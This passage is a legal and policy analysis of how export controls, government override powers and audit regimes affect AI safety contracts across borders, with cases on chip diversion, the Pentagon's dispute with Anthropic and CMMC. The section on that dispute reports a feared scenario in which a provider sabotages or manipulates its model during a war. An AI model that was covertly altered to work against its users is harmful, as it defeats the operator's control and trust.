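A foreign data centre company can also apply for advance approval as a "validated end user", so that it doesn't need a licence for each shipment. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade regulations, lists the conditions as of August 2026. Applicants must have a credible plan or track record on physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and respect for human rights. Neither they nor their parent companies, subsidiaries or staff may have ties to the military or intelligence users named in the rules.

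The Biden administration updated this scheme in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The rule also put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so some of the conditions for approved data centres may change as well.

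BIS also attaches conditions to chip sales to China itself. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and began judging each application separately. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, applicants must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party in the US test the chips, and set up checks on customers and remote access. BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company could find it easier to get an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor.

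These conditions cover where chips go, who uses them and how well the operator guards them, but they do not require anyone to test a model. Outsiders generally cannot read them, because US law treats licensing information as confidential. If the Gulf operator breaks a security condition, BIS can cut off its supply. The German bank, however, cannot sue over a promise made to another government and may never hear of the breach.

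### Microsoft and G42

The best-known attempt to combine a private contract with government licences is Microsoft's deal with G42, OpenAI's partner in Stargate UAE. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's Chinese suppliers, and G42 had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware.

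Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. They drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments and committed to follow US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages from G42 through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

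Washington's main power over the deal is its control of chip export licences. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. Later in November the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or their equivalent, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

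The public evidence that G42 has kept its promises is thin, and much of it comes from Microsoft, which has a stake in G42. The US government has continued to approve chip exports to the UAE, but this is weak evidence of compliance. It suggests that officials have found nothing disqualifying, though they also approve exports for diplomatic and commercial reasons.

Arbitration in London suits a dispute about money. It would help less if the Emirati government wanted something from the data centre, since G42's chairman at the time of the deal, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft might then win damages from G42, but only after security had been compromised.

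Few buyers could copy Microsoft's arrangement with G42. Microsoft offered money, cloud services and access to chips that G42 could hardly get any other way, and the US government could stop the supply. The French integrator has nothing comparable to offer the Gulf operator and has no contract with it.

### Chinese companies in other countries' data centres

For years, US export controls covered the sale of chips but not the rental of their computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS confirmed the position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

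Chinese companies have rented servers abroad to train AI models. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reports that the question of whether these subsidiaries needed a licence arose after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies with headquarters in China still needed a licence wherever they operated, but it allowed genuine data centre operators to continue their existing activities. A BIS spokesperson said the licence requirement had applied since 2023.

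### The November 2026 rule

The US government closed much of the rental gap on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign-based companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will consider applications case by case.

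The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a small cluster by current standards, and by Heim and colleagues' estimate it would need about nineteen years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore also covers companies that only run models or train modest ones. BIS says this is one of its aims, because a finished model can also help with cyberattacks or weapons design.

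Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains three features that make the rule hard to avoid:

- Operators must add together data centres that work as one system, so splitting a customer between linked sites doesn't help.
- The rule covers later changes of use. An operator that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it starts providing computing power above the threshold to a Chinese one.
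- It applies to whoever holds the chips, even if that company was not part of the original sale.

Because of privity, a chip maker's resale terms could not achieve the last of these. Export law attaches the duty to the chip instead.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. An operator that relied on the position BIS took in 2009 has some reason to complain, though the rule gives it time to apply.

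Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Vendors will probably pass that work on by contractually requiring customers to disclose their owners, report changes and accept suspension. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so a Chinese online shop can still rent computing power for such a system.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks they are likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

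Suppose the Gulf operator also rents chips to a Chinese company. If the amount exceeds the threshold and the operator does not get a licence, BIS could refuse to let it buy more chips. The US provider would then have reason to move its model elsewhere, and the German bank's tool could run in another country because of a customer the bank did not know about.

### When end users lie

Vendors rely heavily on what buyers tell them about where chips will go. A buyer typically names an end user and promises not to pass the equipment on. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. A minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia.

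Some cases have already ended in convictions. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their recipients.

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

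*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company that August. The two American departments did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing in their statement. But Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records, and a vendor that profits from each sale has little incentive to doubt its customers.

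On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, two former officials of the server maker Super Micro (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They are charged with conspiring to break export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the case involves more than 1,000 servers and that some of the alleged diversion was for Megaspeed. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

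Inspections may not catch false promises. AFP's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* reports that the conspirators allegedly used "dummy" servers, replicas of machines they had already sent to China, to pass American inspections. Simply counting servers might not expose this kind of fraud, which is one reason for the interest in chips that report their own location.

Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November, the US government charged seventeen people in six investigations involving what it calls billions of dollars' worth of chips. These figures show that diversion was large, but not what share of exports was diverted, because investigators count only the schemes they find. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) adds evidence from the buyers' side.

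Even so, criminal law is a stronger threat than a sales contract. A supplier that discovers a false end-user statement can stop selling and perhaps sue, but the buyer may be a shell company with no assets. Prosecutors can charge the people behind the statement, who can then be arrested if they travel to a country willing to enforce the charges.

### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

The chip industry's objections mostly predate the November rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the Diffusion Rule would impose worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products, regardless of their use or how few chips a buyer had. The new rule partly addresses this complaint by dropping the quotas and setting a threshold for rented computing power. But exporters to the five named countries need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, unless the buyer is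 American.

Ownership checks will cost independent operators with many small customers the most. A large cloud company already has lawyers and software for this work. Operators that serve both Chinese and other customers may also have to separate the two groups physically, because the rule counts linked sites together. An operator might decide it is cheaper to refuse every customer with a Chinese connection, including harmless ones.

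Privacy is a smaller problem than it first appears for the duties in the 2024 proposal. Heim and colleagues note that data protection law protects people rather than companies, and that the vendor needs only a large customer's identity and total usage. The risk would grow if governments later asked for more information. A European public body might reasonably hesitate to use an American cloud that reports on its foreign customers to the US government, and Heim and colleagues accept that US vendors could lose such contracts because of oversight.

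The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. The United States is telling a Malaysian company whom it may serve from a building in Malaysia, under a rule that Malaysians could comment on only after it took effect. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tougher export rules, so a country could face trade penalties for its companies' conduct. The exemption for American firms also gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five countries.

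The American reply is that nobody has to buy American chips, and a government may set conditions on its own technology. That is a fair answer while there is no good substitute, but the conditions give other countries a reason to look for one. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight by one country could push AI work to places with laxer rules, and they wanted several governments to adopt it together. They left the legal details to later research and cited the trouble over the EU-US Privacy Shield as a cautionary example.

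## What happens when a government overrides an AI contract?

American chip rules work through contracts, because a data centre that wants the chips has to accept the US government's terms. Governments can also override contracts by ordering a company to do something, or stop doing it, regardless of what it has promised its customers. The company usually obeys, since the state can fine it or prosecute its managers, while a customer can only sue.

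Overrides come in four kinds, which threaten different safety duties:

| Kind | What the state does | Duties at risk | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | Makes a firm hand over data or model weights | Confidentiality, security of weights | US surveillance of cloud customers |
| Secrecy order | Forbids a firm to mention a demand | Incident notice, access for auditors | Yahoo's secret court case, 2008 |
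| Compelled change of use | Pressures a provider to drop its limits on use | Use restrictions | The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
| Forbidden service | Stops a provider from serving some customers | Notice of model changes, continuity | Two Claude models, June 2026 |

### Access to data and weights

Two American laws matter most for government access to data. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which applies to criminal cases, requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls even if the server is in Frankfurt, although investigators need a judge's warrant to read the content of someone's messages. Section 702, the surveillance statute at the centre of Schrems II, covers foreign intelligence. US intelligence officials estimate that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

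Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives to providers stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so the surveillance can run until about 17 March 2027. A provider that stopped cooperating before then could face a court order and a contempt ruling. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, the provider would also risk heavy fines.

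If Congress does nothing by March, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would remove much of what the EU's Court of Justice objected to in section 702, and European exporters could rewrite their transfer impact assessments. But the lapse would not end interception under Executive Order 12333, and two Senate committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. In November members of both parties wanted to restore the law before the new Congress takes office. Campaigners want any new version to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages, but that would not protect a bank's customers in Germany.

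Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers", a term that Congress widened in 2024. The cloud companies that host most American models clearly qualify. A company that runs its own chatbot and stores the conversations probably does too, though no court seems to have ruled on this publicly. Because the law is about communications, it is more useful to a government that wants to read what people type into a model than to one that wants the model's weights.

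China's National Intelligence Law, adopted on 27 June 2017, has no such limit. It requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, which on its face could include handing over weights, training data or customers' requests. Henri d'Agrain, head of Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy technology, compared the law with section 702 in testimony to a parliamentary inquiry (French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026)). The comparison is fair in that no contract can exempt a company from either law. But an American court approves the section 702 programme each year and officials publish figures on it, while the Chinese law provides for neither. TikTok argues that the Chinese authorities can demand only data stored in China, but this remains unproven.

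These laws affect the bank's two possible suppliers differently. If the French integrator calls a US provider's model, the loan applicants' details pass through a company that American authorities can compel to hand them over. If it runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own French servers, the developer in China never receives the details, so it has none to hand over.

Data stored in Europe is still at risk of reaching US authorities if an American company controls it. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. PPC Land reports that, when senators asked, he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit authorisation. The question concerned data that Microsoft holds for UGAP, which buys for French schools and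 town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

Carniaux also said that Microsoft promises by contract to resist unfounded requests, and that no European company had been affected. His denial is some evidence, because a witness under oath who knew of a secret demand could have declined to answer. But it doesn't answer the Senate's question, which was about the future.

### Orders that a company may not mention

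Contracts often require a supplier to tell its customer about any government demand for data "unless the law forbids it". The exception matters most for surveillance, where the law usually does forbid disclosure. In the United States, Section 702 directives require a provider to help while protecting the secrecy of the collection, and in criminal cases a judge can order a provider not to tell its customer about a warrant. China's intelligence law also requires people who cooperate to keep the secrets they learn by doing so.

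Yahoo's case shows how long such silence can last. Yahoo refused to obey directives under a temporary law that preceded section 702. In 2008 the surveillance court ruled that directives issued before that law expired were still binding, and ordered Yahoo to comply. An appeals court agreed. Yahoo had fought harder for its users than most contracts would require, but it could not tell them. The appeals court left the company's name out of the censored ruling it published in January 2009, and Yahoo's role became public only in 2013. The next year Yahoo revealed that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

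Even the court's orders are secret at first. In April 2026 two senators asked the government to publish, within fifteen days, the order that renewed section 702 surveillance. It was still unpublished in early December.

Some companies get around secrecy by regularly stating that they have received no secret orders, and dropping the statement when one arrives. A buyer's contract could require its supplier to certify this every month. A missing certificate would at least warn the buyer that something had happened. But a government could treat the omission as an illegal disclosure, and nobody can be sure how a court would rule. Similarly, under standard contractual clauses (SCCs), a data importer that cannot explain a problem must still tell the exporter that it cannot comply.

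### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) begins its account of the dispute with Anthropic relaxing its rules for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The relaxed rules let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits applied to the Department through the companies that ran Claude on its platforms, which had agreed to Anthropic's policy.

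In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions. It wanted a term that let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

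On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The Department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Department formally made the designation on 3 March. The next day a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

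The Department had a serious argument. An elected government answers for how its armed forces fight, and Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto. The official in charge of the negotiations also said that Anthropic expected the Department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. The Department's claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war was weaker.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had used two statutes. In August the district court in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The court rejected the sabotage theory on the facts, since Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, or alter or switch off a model already on the Department's systems. The court agreed that the Department could buy its AI elsewhere.

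The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, rejected Anthropic's challenge to the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It had already refused to suspend the designation in April, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

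No one asked either court to enforce the usage limits. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the customer. The government never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it can force an AI company to drop a safety restriction. A bank or hospital that refused Anthropic's terms would have bought another product, but the Department could also punish the company outside the contract, which made this an attempted override and not just a failed negotiation.

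The California court also found that the limits were "purely contractual". If the Department had accepted the limits and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably not have known. Anthropic could instead have trained Claude to refuse the banned uses, which would be harder to ignore. But the appeals court accepted a fear of that kind of design choice as grounds for excluding the company. A provider that sells to its own military may have to choose between a contract clause whose observance it cannot check and a technical safeguard that the military regards as sabotage.

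The dispute could easily have affected foreign customers. Under Hegseth's announcement, a French integrator that also sold something to the US military would have had to drop Claude from the German bank's credit tool. Government lawyers later retreated. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, their position is that the designation does not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work.

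### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control that covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). If any of those employees worked on the models' safety, the order also locked out people who could have helped to fix a fault.

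After a US order limiting foreign access, Anthropic turned off two of its top-tier models for everyone, including Americans (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). It had country rules and ownership checks for its customers, but these do not establish each user's nationality. Access returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis by Lawfare, which argued that the US government now had a licensing system for AI models in practice.

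Anthropic said that the export control order did not specify the security concerns (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government checks of new models before release. A senior official later blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

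There is little public evidence of what foreign customers lost. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos, so few can have depended on either. An order against a model that banks had used for a year would do far more damage. The French integrator would have to find a replacement, test it on loan applications and explain to the bank why the scores had changed.

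### Who pays when the state stops the service

The outcome depends mostly on two common clauses. A force majeure clause excuses a company that cannot perform because of an event outside its control, such as a war, a flood or an act of government. It usually requires the company to give prompt notice and limit the damage, and it often lets either side leave if the interruption lasts too long. A compliance-with-law clause can be a promise to obey the law, which gives the customer a claim if the company breaks it, or a permission to suspend the service whenever the law requires. The permission protects only the provider, so buyers should check which one they are signing.

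If the June order had covered the credit tool, Anthropic could have relied on clauses like these, and its terms promise no notice of changes. The integrator would have been more exposed. It owes the bank a working tool, and it would have had to pay unless its own contract also excused it for orders by foreign governments against its suppliers. Lawyers need to pass excuses down a chain of contracts as carefully as they pass down duties.

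A provider normally cannot plead force majeure for an event it caused. If Anthropic's handling of Fable's weaknesses was reckless, a customer could argue that the company caused the order. To prove this, the customer would need the government's reasons for the order. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the customer could then recover at most a year's fees.

European customers buy from Anthropic Ireland under Irish law, but the US government issued the order. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, an Irish court may give effect to a foreign ban that makes it illegal to perform the contract in the country where it must be performed. Anthropic Ireland would argue that this country is the United States, where its parent company is based. A customer whose requests went to a data centre in Europe could dispute that.

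### How far Schrems II applies

The central point of Schrems II is that private promises do not bind states, and this applies to AI with little change. A buyer of AI therefore has to consider the law and politics of the provider's country as well as the contract.

In the Schrems cases, the contract was supposed to protect people from the foreign state, but with AI the state may want the same safety duty as the buyer. The official reason for the June order was a safety complaint, and American export licences already require some foreign data centres to guard their chips. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The Pentagon, however, demanded fewer restrictions. A court would therefore have to ask what the state uses each power for, and could not treat its power over AI companies as a defect in itself.

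The harm is also different, so suspension, the main remedy for data transfers, is much less effective here. A company that stops sending personal data abroad protects the people the data describes, at least from then on. If the German bank stops using a model because a foreign army has had the model's safeguards removed, the bank's customers may be slightly better off, but the people the army might harm are no safer. They could be in any country, and the bank has no contract with them.

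Finally, EU law does not generally ban the use of an AI system on the ground that a foreign state has power over its maker. The ban on data transfers applies if the bank sends applicants' details abroad, but not if the integrator runs a foreign model on French servers. The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system depends on a judgment about the system itself, and a deployer need not assess American or Chinese law as it would in a transfer impact assessment.

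The EU could pass such a ban, which would give buyers the bargaining power that data exporters already have. But it would be very hard to apply, because the best models come from American companies and the best open-weight ones from China, and both governments have shown they will intervene. A strict test could leave European firms with few good models to use, while a loose one would require small companies to assess foreign intelligence law, as transfer impact assessments already do.

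### What companies can do about overrides

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" hosting, which is supposed to keep foreign governments away from European data. Microsoft says its version keeps data in Europe under European law, with European staff controlling access and customers controlling the encryption. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* objects that Microsoft is still an American company and would have to hand over data if the US authorities insisted. This objection is correct for any data Microsoft can read. European staff and servers help against careless access and some informal pressure, but they do not change who owns the company.

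Encryption with keys that only the customer holds is stronger, because a provider cannot hand over data it cannot decrypt. When the messaging service Signal received an American grand jury subpoena in 2026, it could supply only the date an account was created and when it last connected. The integrator could protect its stored logs in the same way, but it would lose the logs if it lost the keys. However, encryption cannot protect loan applicants' details while the model reads them, and it offers no protection against an order to withdraw the model.

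A promise to contest orders is easier to get. Microsoft France repeated its promise to a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026 (French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026)). The promise helps most when an order is sloppy or goes beyond the law, because the customer may never learn of the order and so cannot object itself. It helps little against a lawful order, as Meta found. Article 48 of the GDPR gives the provider another argument, because it recognises a foreign demand for personal data only if the demand rests on an international agreement. An American judge may consider that argument and still enforce a warrant.

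Contesting an order also takes time. Anthropic needed six months to win in California and lost in Washington a month later. In June, it obeyed the withdrawal order the same day. A bank whose credit tool has stopped working cannot wait for a judgment. Its contract should require the integrator to keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from a company in another country, and should let the bank leave without penalty if an order lasts more than a few weeks.

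The best protection against most overrides is for the integrator to run an open-weight model itself. A foreign government cannot withdraw that copy, change its rules of use or secretly read the requests through the developer. French authorities could still do some of these things, but the bank can challenge them in courts it knows. The integrator would give up the strongest closed models and need its own chips. Those chips are probably American, and the US government can block sales of new ones.

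## How can a safety clause be checked and enforced across a border?

Most breaches of safety promises involve no government. A supplier skips a test or leaves a server unpatched, and doesn't mention it. The buyer has to discover the breach and then get the supplier to fix it or pay, and both are harder when the supplier is abroad. The US Defense Department has spent about ten years trying to discover such breaches, and has found it difficult even with American contractors.

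### What the Pentagon found when it looked

The US contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires defence contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Since 2016 they have had to meet 110 security requirements from a US government standard, NIST SP 800-171. At first the US Department of Defense relied on contractors to attest to their own compliance by accepting the clause, and contracting offices had no process for checking their networks.

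The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found security weaknesses, such as weak passwords, at all nine contractors it examined. The auditors had picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but the other 17 had expired contracts, held no controlled unclassified information or kept it on government systems. Nine companies are too few to show how common the weaknesses were. The audit also found that contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

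The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that officials were still not checking. A rule from late 2020 required checks, but only for new and extended contracts.

Congress had meanwhile ordered the department to build a consistent framework, which became the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. Its main purpose was to check promises that contractors had already made. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the three levels of the revised 2024 version:

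| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

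The department began a 36-month rollout on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside certification was due a year later, but on 13 July 2026 the department suspended it. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a government estimate that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. GAO reports that the department's estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, so the $593,800 figure may include the cost of preparing for one.

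Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that officials then had to remove outside assessments from tenders and contracts. Self-assessments and some government checks continue. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for industry comments, and that over half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October.

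The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors, told the department that self-attestation had already failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the case of LOGZONE, an Alabama company that worked for the Navy, supports the claim. Companies score themselves on a scale from -203 to 110. LOGZONE gave itself 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In 2024 government assessors gave it -170. LOGZONE is only one company, but contractors in general seem to doubt their self-assessments, even as the scores reached a record high, according to Poireault's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026).

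### Penalties for false statements

LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle the case under the False Claims Act, an American law against knowingly making false claims for government money. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on its behalf and keep a share, which is useful when only insiders know about a breach. In the LOGZONE case, though, the government's own assessment found the problem, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*.

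The US government recovered more than $52 million in cybersecurity cases under the False Claims Act in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, three times as much as the year before (Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries*, 2026). The money came from nine settlements, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Justice Announces US$6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025*. It made up less than 1% of that year's total recoveries under the Act, which the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B* called the highest ever in a single year. Nine settlements are also few compared with the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the Department of Defense.

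The amounts companies pay vary widely. The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in a case that included an inaccurate self-score, according to Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026). Honeywell Aerospace, a far bigger company, paid less than half as much in a September 2026 case covered in Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* (2026).

The smallest case may be the most useful for AI because it involved a subcontractor. Swiss Automation, which makes machined parts for government contractors, paid about $420,000 over poor protection of technical drawings, according to Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025). Because of privity, the government would normally have no contract claim against such a supplier, but the False Claims Act also covers those who cause someone else to make a false claim. The contract rules similarly let the department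 get information directly from subcontractors, rather than through each contractor above them, by requiring subcontractors to enter their self-assessments and affirmations in a government database, as the Federal Register (2025) explains.

A German bank cannot rely on the False Claims Act, but it can ask its suppliers for specific statements of fact, signed by a named manager. A statement such as "We ran these tests on this version on these dates" is easier to disprove than a promise to use "industry-standard safety practices." A supplier that knowingly makes a false statement may face a fraud claim, and many legal systems do not let a company cap its liability for its own fraud.

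The cost problem that stopped CMMC should be smaller for AI models. The Pentagon wanted assessors to visit many companies, about three-quarters of them small, and GAO criticised it for having no plan for a shortage of assessors. There are far fewer large model providers, and one good assessment of a provider could serve thousands of customers. Half a million dollars can put a machine shop out of the market, but it would be a small expense for OpenAI or Anthropic. However, qualified assessors may be even scarcer than in cybersecurity, and they have no agreed standard like the 110 requirements.

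### Regulators with a right of entry

Financial regulators have long supervised banks that outsource important work. In the UK, SYSC 8, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, sets rules on access to a supplier's data and premises and leaves the bank fully responsible for what its supplier does.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires similar terms in more detail. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its chosen auditors and its supervisors unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. It must also provide a transition period so that the bank can move elsewhere without a break in service. Banks may share the cost of an audit and use outside certificates, but over time they cannot rely on certificates alone.

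DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist model developer. An overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

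Outside the EU, the overseer can inspect a site only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. DORA partly makes up for this by letting banks use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within twelve months of its designation. The subsidiary gives EU regulators a company they can reach, and a supplier that refuses to set one up loses its EU bank customers.

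Once the UK Treasury designates a company as a critical third party, the company must report serious incidents to regulators and to the financial firms affected. Regulators can order an independent expert review, censure the company publicly or stop it from serving the financial sector. The threat of these measures is more useful than damages for enforcing a safety clause, because no bank has to prove a loss.

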